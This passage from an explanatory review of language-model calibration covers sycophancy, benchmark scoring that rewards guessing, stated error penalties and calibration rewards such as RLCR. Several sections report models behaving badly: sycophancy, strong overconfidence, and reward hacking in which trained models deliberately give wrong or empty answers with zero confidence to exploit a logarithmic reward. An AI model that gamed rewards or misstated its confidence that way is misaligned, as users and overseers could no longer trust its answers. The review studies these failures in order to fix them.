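| Trained on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Trained to agree | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

On 1,000 MMLU questions, the ECE of the sycophantic model was only 0.006 higher than at the start, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.38). Despite the paper's title, the experiment did not find a collapse in calibration. Sahoo suggests that the training was too weak, partly because the model was resistant to it. Before training, the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, a very small sample.

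The test may also have missed the most likely harm, which is that a sycophantic model becomes badly overconfident whenever a user suggests something false. Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities of the option letters on standard MMLU questions, where no user suggests an answer. A model with this problem might still be nearly as well calibrated as before on those questions.

### Confidence in its own answers

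Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models an MMLU question with a proposed answer, placed either in the user's message or in the model's own previous reply, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were more confident in the answer when it was in their own reply, the opposite of what one would expect from sycophancy.

| How the model gave its confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answer | Extra ECE |
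|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 16 points | 0.10 |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 0.26 |

These are averages over the six open models. The same effect appeared on grade-school mathematics, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options. GPT-5.2 was also 8 to 22 points more confident in answers presented as its own, depending on the method.

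The researchers asked about each of the four options in turn. Only one can be right, so the confidences should add up to 100%. Their totals averaged between 135% and 243% when the user gave the answers, and between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own reply as one it must have had good reason to give. Language models usually have no explicit way to tell whether they wrote a piece of text, as Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022, but a chat format gives them that information.

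The researchers had inserted most of these "own" answers, including three wrong options for every question, so the experiment measures the effect of the label, not of having worked out an answer. It tested only tuned models, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning or the chat format creates the bias.

### Why "base models" can have an ECE of 0.04 or 0.49

Reports on the calibration of base models seem to contradict each other. Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly all of them well calibrated when they answered directly, while Ma and colleagues found an ECE above 0.3 for every "base" model they tested on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. These results for Qwen3 models show how much measured calibration depends on the model, task and confidence measure.

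| Model | Task | Confidence from | ECE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, pretrained only | MMLU | Option letter | 0.04 | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues |
| 4B, pretrained only | MMLU | Stated percentage for each option | 0.45 | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues |
| 8B, post-trained | CommonsenseQA | Final choice after reasoning | 0.17 | Yaldiz and colleagues |
| 8B, post-trained | MATH-500 | Tokens of the whole solution | 0.08 | Ma and colleagues |
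| 8B, post-trained | AIME 2025 | Tokens of the whole solution | 0.49 | Ma and colleagues |
| 8B, post-trained | AIME 2025 | Stated number | 0.67 | Ma and colleagues |

Part of the contradiction comes from the word "base". In reinforcement learning experiments, it often means the model at the start of the experiment, which may already have been post-trained. Ma and colleagues, for example, use it for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions. High ECEs for such models are weak evidence of how well calibrated a model is after pretraining alone.

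Difficulty accounts for much of the rest. An overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate. For token confidence, that rate was 15% on MATH-500 and 80% on AIME 2025, a much harder competition. The ECE was 0.08 on MATH-500, about half the maximum, and 0.49 on AIME 2025, about three fifths of the maximum. By this measure, the model was roughly as overconfident on one as on the other, although its ECE was six times as high on AIME 2025.

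Calibration depends on how researchers measure confidence, even for the same pretrained model and the same questions, as the first two rows show. The model assigns a probability to each answer letter with all four options in view, and next-word training adjusts such probabilities directly. Their calibration still depends on the prompt's format. Kadavath and colleagues found that replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, and that a few worked examples in the prompt improved it. Stating a percentage is a different task, and a model can do it badly even when its letter probabilities are accurate.

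Ma and colleagues define the probability of a whole solution as the product of its token probabilities, but that product would be close to zero for most long solutions, so an average of 0.88 implies some correction for length. The result indicates how predictable the wording was, token by token. A model can assign high probability to every token of a standard but mistaken derivation, and the theory of why pretraining calibrates answers does not imply that this number is calibrated.

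It is unclear whether tuned models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their own probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that it was substantially better for ChatGPT and GPT-4, even after a temperature correction to the models' own probabilities. For the six tuned models on MMLU, however, the average ECE was 0.22 from the probabilities of the option letters and 0.61 from stated percentages. But those models had to rate every option, and three quarters of the options were wrong, so a model that replied "80%" each time would have an ECE of 0.55. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, the models rated answers they had chosen themselves, which are right much more often.

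## How test scoring rewards guessing, and how to change it

Like a right-or-wrong reward, most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is a major reason hallucinations survive post-training. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the size of the penalty in the question itself.

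### The best strategy on a right-or-wrong test

On such a test, a model's expected score for a response is the probability that the response is correct, and its score for abstaining is zero. At least one possible response is correct, so the probabilities of all the responses add up to at least 1. If there are finitely many responses, at least one must have a probability above zero. Giving that response earns a higher expected score than abstaining, however little the model knows.

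A guess of "10 September" for an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 people will get about three right and 997 wrong, and it will rank above a model that abstains every time. Letting the model search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

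Kalai and colleagues compare language models' guessing to students bluffing in a written exam. A good bluff is a specific answer such as "30 September", because "sometime in autumn" can't earn the point. The journal article describes language models as "always in exam mode", whereas people also learn outside school that confident errors are embarrassing.

Test scores can influence a model even if its developer never trains on the test, because developers use them to choose training data, architectures and algorithms. A technique that makes a model abstain more often will usually lower its accuracy and make the model look worse. This argument about incentives is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not compare models developed under different scoring rules, so the size of the effect is unknown.

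### The penalty that sets a threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability p should answer if its expected score is above zero:

$$p-L(1-p)>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

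The table gives the penalty for four thresholds and the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Penalty L | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.

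A tester can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstentions instead of subtracting points for errors. A correct answer then scores 1, an abstention t and an error 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L again, so both versions rank models in the same order. Kalai and colleagues find the partial-credit version easier to explain: if abstaining earns 75% of the credit, guessing makes sense only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

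Kalai and colleagues credit the idea to C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which studied pattern recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. Chow's rule is to decline when the probability of the most likely class is below a fixed threshold. No other rule makes fewer errors while declining equally often. The threshold depends on the penalty for an error relative to the penalty for declining, just as t depends on L.

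The best policy therefore depends on the penalty. The model from the abstention example is 99% sure on 40% of questions, 80% sure on 30% and 30% sure on the rest, and its confidence always matches how often it is right. These are its average scores per question under three policies.

| Penalty | Answer everything | Answer if at least 50% sure | Answer if at least 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.73** | 0.64 | 0.40 |
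| 1 | 0.45 | **0.57** | 0.39 |
| 3 | −0.10 | **0.44** | 0.38 |
| 9 | −1.74 | 0.06 | **0.36** |

No policy in the table is best under every penalty, so even a perfectly calibrated model can't select the best one without information about the penalty.

### Telling the model the rules

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can see how the test scores errors and abstentions. They suggest adding an instruction to each question to answer only if you are more than t confident, since a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For t = 0, the instruction is to make a best guess even if unsure. Some human exams also penalize wrong answers, or used to, and state the rule in their instructions. They include India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE.

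Hallucination researchers had used error penalties before, but mostly without stating them in the prompt. One exception the preprint mentions is a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, which put the penalties in its prompts. Stating the penalty also makes it easier for developers to accept a test. They may never agree on how bad a mistake is in general, but they can agree on how to score a model whose prompt states the penalty, even if the tester chose the penalty at random.

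When penalties are stated, the best policy at every threshold t is to abstain if the chance of being right is below t and to answer otherwise. The preprint calls this behavioral calibration, although its definition says "greater than" where it should say "less than". The journal article uses the term "controllable abstention" for a model that performs well across penalties.

Behavioral calibration is closely related to answer calibration. If a model answers a question at t = 0.5 but abstains at t = 0.75, it is behaving as if its confidence were between the two. A tester can measure the model's confidence from these choices, without asking for a number or adding up the probabilities of the many wordings of an answer.

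A test that covers all thresholds equally also rewards accurate confidence. Suppose the tester draws t evenly from between 0 and 1, and pays 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. A model that is right with probability p, but acts as if its confidence were q, answers whenever t is below q. Its average score is

$$pq+\int_q^1 t\,dt=\frac{1+p^2}{2}-\frac{(p-q)^2}{2}$$

The score is highest when q equals p, and misjudging p lowers it by half the squared error, so the test amounts to a strictly proper scoring rule. A single threshold is a much weaker test because it checks only whether p and q are on the same side of t. At t = 0.5, a model that acts 99% confident when it is right 60% of the time loses no points.

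### Ten benchmarks

Special tests for hallucination already exist, but Kalai and colleagues think that adding more won't help much. They contrast hallucination with the habit of starting replies with "Certainly". A single test can stop that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. Abstaining does lower scores on almost every test that grades only accuracy, so the mainstream benchmarks have to change.

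To check how common such scoring is, they examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards in June 2025. Nine of them gave no credit for "I don't know":

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MuSR, which consist wholly or partly of multiple-choice questions
- Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH, where a grader compares the answer with a reference solution
- IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows instructions
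- SWE-bench, which tests whether a software patch works
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions

The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, a reply that doesn't help solve the user's problem scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some hallucinated content can score 5 or 6. Language-model graders may add to the problem, because they sometimes accept long wrong solutions, even in mathematics.

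The sample is small, and one of the leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Some less prominent tests do reward abstention. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose listed correct answer is that nobody can know.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which was above 70% for most models at the time. Kalai and colleagues argue that reporting this error can't replace penalizing wrong answers. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has the maximum. The first model's confidence is accurate, but many users would prefer not to see its answers, and some ignore low-confidence warnings.

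### The SimpleQA experiment

The journal article tests whether stated penalties would change which technique looks better on a benchmark. It applies the earlier check, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree, to the same four models of late 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The questions appeared as usual in one condition and with the scoring rule in the other. Each cell gives the average score without and with the check.

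| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

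The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it even though it removes errors. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised all four models' scores, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

The check also raised scores in the second column, where the models didn't know about the penalty, so the penalty alone was enough to show a benefit from the check. Even without the check, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, because the models began to withhold some of their doubtful answers.

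The gains in the third column are less informative. Abstaining can't help when there is no penalty for wrong answers, so for that column the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The small improvements show that a developer could use two answers without losing accuracy, but they don't show that abstaining is harmless.

Stating the rule can also reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison between o4-mini and the more cautious GPT-5-mini, with and without an instruction to guess.

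| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | No penalty, make your best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | No penalty, make your best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini is less accurate than the other model by default but overtakes it when told to guess. When it stopped abstaining, it answered about 62 more questions per 100 but gained only about six correct answers, so it had been right to abstain on roughly nine in ten of those questions.

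The four larger models usually abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only when it was more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. It could also mean that the models applied the rule badly, because a test with stated penalties measures both how well a model judges whether its answers are right and how well it applies the rule.

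### Rewards and principles in the prompt

If models respond to a stated scoring scheme, users might reduce errors by writing one into the prompt. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I-CALM* on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure. They asked the model for an answer and a confidence score, and told it that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. Their prompt also listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

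The researchers then asked the model for its best guess on every question it had declined. They scored its abstentions as the share of its wrong answers that it withheld minus the share of its correct answers that it withheld. Perfect abstention would score 1, and random abstention would score about 0.

The table compares I-CALM with three alternatives: asking the bare question, giving the model permission to say "I don't know", and applying a cutoff to the model's stated confidence, set to match I-CALM's coverage. Each cell shows coverage, then the share of answers given that were wrong.

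| Model | Question only | May say "I don't know" | Confidence cutoff | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 53% | 29%, 22% | 56%, 32% | 56%, 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100%, 44% | 70%, 33% | 71%, 33% | 71%, 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96%, 68% | 0.2%, 12% | 45%, 57% | 45%, 52% |

For GPT-5 mini, the I-CALM prompt reduced wrong answers from about 52 to 20 per 100 questions and correct ones from about 45 to 36. Simply permitting models to abstain had unpredictable effects. It worked about as well as I-CALM for Gemini but made Llama abstain on almost every question.

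Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improves abstention quality by 28.7% over the confidence cutoff, averaged over the three models. Most of this gain comes from Llama, where quality was 78% higher than with the cutoff. It was 16% higher for Gemini and 8% lower for GPT-5 mini. The full prompt gave better abstentions than simpler versions of itself in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set.

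Removing one part of the prompt at a time showed what each contributed for GPT-5 mini.

| Prompt | Coverage | Wrong among answers given | Abstention quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without confidence score | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

However, the models did not use the scoring rule to calculate when to answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p) on average and abstaining scores 0.4, so a model should answer only if p is above 70%. All three models were right on less than 70% of the answers they gave, so they would all have scored higher by never answering. This agrees with the overconfidence on SimpleQA.

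Extreme payoffs make the problem clearer. The next table is again for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, and the threshold is the confidence above which answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining.

| Correct / wrong / abstain | Threshold | Wrong answers held back | Correct answers given | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% | 41.8% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% | 44.5% |
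| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% | 42.5% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% | 28.5% |

A hundredfold increase in the penalty for errors made practically no difference, although it should have stopped nearly all answers. A reward of 40 points for abstaining did have an effect, but GPT-5 mini still gave two thirds of its correct answers, which earned only 1 point each. Overconfidence can't explain that result, because abstaining would have scored higher even if the model had been certain. The model evidently treated the scoring rules as a hint to be more or less cautious. The formula t/(1 − t) sets the right incentive for a model that maximizes its score, but a model may need training before it responds accurately to that incentive.

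The study covers only short questions with one verifiable answer. Zong and colleagues note that the prompt helps the model choose which answers to give but doesn't add to its knowledge, so when the model was forced to guess, it was wrong nearly as often as before.

### Error and abstention rates in 2026

Some developers already report a score that penalizes errors. Anthropic subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones to get a net score, which corresponds to a penalty of 1. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions that models answer without web search. Mythos Preview got 60.1% right, compared with 41% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong and a net score of about 33.

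About 31% of the answers Mythos Preview gave were wrong. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the same replies would score about −21 per 100 questions. The model's usual behavior would suit only users who consider a wrong answer not much worse than no answer. The negative score doesn't prove the model was overconfident, since nobody had told it about such a penalty.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions without search. It gave more correct and more wrong answers, and its net score was slightly lower. When a wrong answer loses one point, models with quite different policies on when to abstain can evidently get almost the same score.

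OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different kind of test, built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. The test measured how often a new model's reply contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings with little reasoning. Because OpenAI chose conversations that had already led to errors, the error rates are much higher than in normal use.

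OpenAI also gave an overall hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, according to The Next Web (2026). But a model can make fewer errors by knowing more or by answering less often, and the system card's section on hallucinations gives no abstention rate to help separate the two. The launch post carried a disclaimer that scores were the maximum at any level of effort, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). If that applies to the hallucination rate too, 4.2% is Astra's rate at its best setting, not its typical one. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

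Independent benchmarks can rank the same model very differently depending on how they count abstentions. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy and came first on the AA-Omniscience Index, which weighs correct recall against invented facts. But it came only 15th on the benchmark's non-hallucination rate, which measures how often a model abstains on the questions it fails to answer correctly.

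Two invented models show how this can happen.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Right minus wrong | Wrong share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable guesser | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Cautious model | 30 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 14% |

The guesser has the better net score because it knows twice as many of the answers, but it seldom abstains on the rest. Both rankings are valid, but a user who can't check answers should give the last column more weight than an accuracy leaderboard does. Used alone, that column would favor a model that never answers.

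### Objections to stated penalties

Real users almost never say how confident a model should be before it answers, so a model could learn to follow stated thresholds in tests and still guess in ordinary conversations. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. They reply that a stated rule lets a model distinguish exams from other situations, as students do. In the preprint, they also allow the threshold to go in the system message, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. The operator of a medical service could then set a high threshold without relying on patients to ask for one. None of this shows that a model would use a sensible threshold when nobody sets one.

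A single penalty also treats all errors alike. Inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than misstating how many people an elevator can carry, and overstating that number is worse than understating it. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm in each case, but they consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the application and the user. If the test states the penalty, the tester doesn't have to judge the harm, but the test no longer measures whether a model can recognize a dangerous mistake by itself. They acknowledge that a test with unstated, context-specific scores could measure this.

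Finally, "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories. A model can say "I would guess", leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant, and a biography may contain one false date among fifty correct statements. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues call the scheme a "false trichotomy" but defend it as better than a false dichotomy because it lets the model decline to answer. Exact probabilities don't always work well in conversation either, and they give the example of a chatbot saying it is 1/365 certain of a birthday. They want tests to give credit for ordinary expressions of doubt, but their own scoring doesn't yet do this.

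## Training rewards that pay for accurate confidence

Current models adjust their caution when a prompt states a scoring rule, but they don't follow the rule precisely. Developers can instead build the rule into the training reward. The model writes an answer followed by a number q, its confidence that the answer is right, and the reward depends on both q and the answer's correctness. An ordinary reward depends only on correctness, which is one reason it leaves models overconfident.

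### One point minus the squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the usual point for a correct answer and subtract the squared error of the confidence. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

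$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2]-(1-p)\,q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(p-q)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability of being right. In the earlier example, the model's first answer is right 60% of the time and its second is right 40% of the time. Giving the first answer with 60% confidence yields an expected reward of 0.36, and giving the second with 40% confidence yields 0.16. Claiming 100% confidence in the first answer lowers its expected reward to 0.20.

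Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

This reward may weaken the incentive to learn very hard problems, because p² grows slowly when p is small. Improving from a 5% to a 10% chance of being right adds only 0.0075 to this reward, compared with 0.05 to a right-or-wrong reward.

### When a deliberate mistake earns more

The logarithmic penalty behind cross-entropy is also a proper scoring rule, so it looks like an equally good choice. A right answer would earn 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). Honest confidence is still best, and its expected reward is

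$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19. But a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0, because its confidence is perfectly accurate. The next table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt. The last column doubles the weight of the squared error.

| Chance of being right | Squared error | Logarithmic | Squared error, doubled |
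|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

With the logarithmic penalty, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than the model's best answer whenever that best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. With the doubled squared error, this happens below 50%.

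Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give a general test for this loophole. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. An honest model expects W(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), whose slope is

$$W'(p)=f(p)-g(p)+\bigl[p f'(p)+(1-p)g'(p)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is zero because honest confidence is the best choice. More accurate answers therefore never lose reward as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every level of confidence. For the squared error with weight k, the difference f − g is 1 − k + 2kq, which is never negative if k is at most 1. RLCR's reward uses k = 1, the largest weight that meets this condition. For the logarithmic penalty, the difference is 1 + ln(q/(1 − q)), which becomes negative at low q and falls without limit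 as q approaches zero.

Damani and colleagues demonstrated the loophole in a guessing game. A model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. Trained with the squared-error reward, the model was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. Trained with the logarithmic reward, it gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its accuracy and ECE were both zero.

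The loophole also matters for ordinary questions. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. They randomly removed two passages from each question, sometimes including ones the model needed. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
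| Squared error (RLCR) | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Squared error, doubled | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Logarithmic | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Logarithmic, weight 0.19 | 63% | 42% | 21% |

With the doubled squared error, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions but more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it gave up on questions it was unlikely to get right. Some of its replies were "Unknown" with zero confidence. The small logarithmic weight in the last row was safe because the model could not state a confidence low enough to exploit the loophole.

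Models don't always fail when a reward gives them an incentive to. On one set of mathematics problems, both the logarithmic and the doubled reward reduced accuracy to zero, but on another the logarithmic reward lowered it by 2 to 6 percentage points and the doubled one by less than 1. Damani and colleagues found no deliberate mistakes when they used the logarithmic reward on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the squared error.

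### RLCR in and out of its training domain

For their main experiments, Damani and colleagues started from the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B. The model reasoned, gave an answer, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and then wrote a confidence. They trained one copy on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked one or both of the passages needed to answer them, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested each copy in its own domain and on five or six other sets of questions. For comparison, they trained a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to judge the right-or-wrong model's answers.

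Each cell shows accuracy, ECE and discrimination, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Training | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model, HotpotQA) | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, right or wrong | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, right or wrong, plus classifier | 63.0%, 0.07, 0.66 | 53.9%, 0.24, 0.58 |
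| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |
| Mathematics, right or wrong | 72.9%, 0.26, 0.47 | 52.5%, 0.49, 0.52 |
| Mathematics, right or wrong, plus classifier | 72.9%, 0.10, 0.78 | 52.5%, 0.33, 0.55 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7%, 0.10, 0.67 | 50.9%, 0.25, 0.60 |

After right-or-wrong training on HotpotQA, the ECE equals the error rate in both columns, so the model must have stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer. RLCR corrected this overconfidence, and accuracy in the training domain fell by less than 1 point. In other domains, RLCR roughly halved the ECE, but Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting 0.21 to 0.25 is still high. The model's confidences also remained inconsistent in those domains. When it gave different answers to the same question in separate attempts, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

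Most of the improvement came from the reward. The HotpotQA model's ECE was 0.09 without the written analysis, while asking the right-or-wrong model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The size of the gain depends on the model. In the same experiment with Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered the ECE only from 0.36 to 0.23.

A warm-up on 500 written analyses further improved the mathematics model's calibration, to an ECE of 0.08 in mathematics and 0.18 in other domains, but its accuracy in other domains fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer while reasoning and then wrote an apparently random number in the answer field. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised that accuracy to 49.8%.

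### Lower confidence or better ranking?

A model can improve its ECE by lowering its confidence on every question, until it resembles Dawid's forecaster who gives the yearly average every day. If it is right on 62% of questions and always states 62%, the average squared error of its confidence (the Brier score) is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. To get a lower score, the model needs some ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

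On HotpotQA, the Brier score was 0.37 after right-or-wrong training and 0.21 after RLCR. Stating 62% confidence for every answer could have produced all but about 0.03 of that improvement. The rest required confidence scores that better separated right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's discrimination of 0.69 shows that it did this, but its larger effect was to lower confidence.

Another of Damani and colleagues' experiments did little more than lower the model's confidence. They took the model already trained on right-or-wrong rewards and trained it further, rewarding only a low squared error in its stated confidence and leaving the reasoning and the answer out of the update. The ECE fell to 0.08 with accuracy at 62.0%, but discrimination was only 0.53, and the Brier score of 0.24 was no better than giving every answer the same confidence would achieve. When they applied the same reward to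 the whole reply, the model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, because nothing rewarded being right.

They also tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they told the model never to abstain and asked for its confidence, its ECE was 0.31 and its discrimination was 0.61. Like a test with a single threshold, this reward gives little incentive for accurate confidence.

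### Training across all thresholds

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to train a single model to handle every threshold. At first, they drew a threshold t at random for each training problem and stated it in the prompt, with the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. This failed with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which abstained about equally often at every threshold, even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

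In their second approach, the model doesn't see a threshold. It states a confidence q, and a simple program withholds the answer if q is below t. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention, which keeps the size of the penalty within bounds. Averaged over all thresholds, as in the test that draws its threshold at random, it becomes

$$2cq+2\int_q^1 t\,dt-1=2cq-q^2$$

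This is RLCR's reward written differently. Training a model to abstain at every threshold therefore requires the same signal as training it to report its confidence honestly, and the user can choose the threshold after training.

Weighting some thresholds more than others produces other rewards. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward without the loophole is a weighted average of the original penalties, plus constants. With equal weights, a right answer earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q), so a mistake made with 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points. If the true chance is 60%, overstating it by 20 points lowers the expected reward about twice as much as understating it by 20, whereas the squared error penalizes both equally. In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence more produced less overconfident models. But on one set of mathematics problems,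 the equal-weight reward cut accuracy from 39–53%, depending on difficulty, to 23–33%. This reward gives no incentive for deliberate mistakes, so it may have lowered accuracy by making training harder.

Wu and colleagues also tried putting more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, which gives a logarithmic reward. But they limited confidence to between ε and 1 − ε, for a small ε, and set the reward at the lowest confidence to zero. An honest attempt with a better than ε chance of success then has a positive expected reward, which closes the loophole.

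Their third method doesn't require the model to state its confidence. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward. With a right-or-wrong reward and a squared-error loss, the critic's prediction at the end of a reply estimates the chance that the reply is right.

The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The last column counts wrong answers given with at least 50% confidence plus right answers given with less than 50%.

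| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | Discrimination | Wrong side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 66% |
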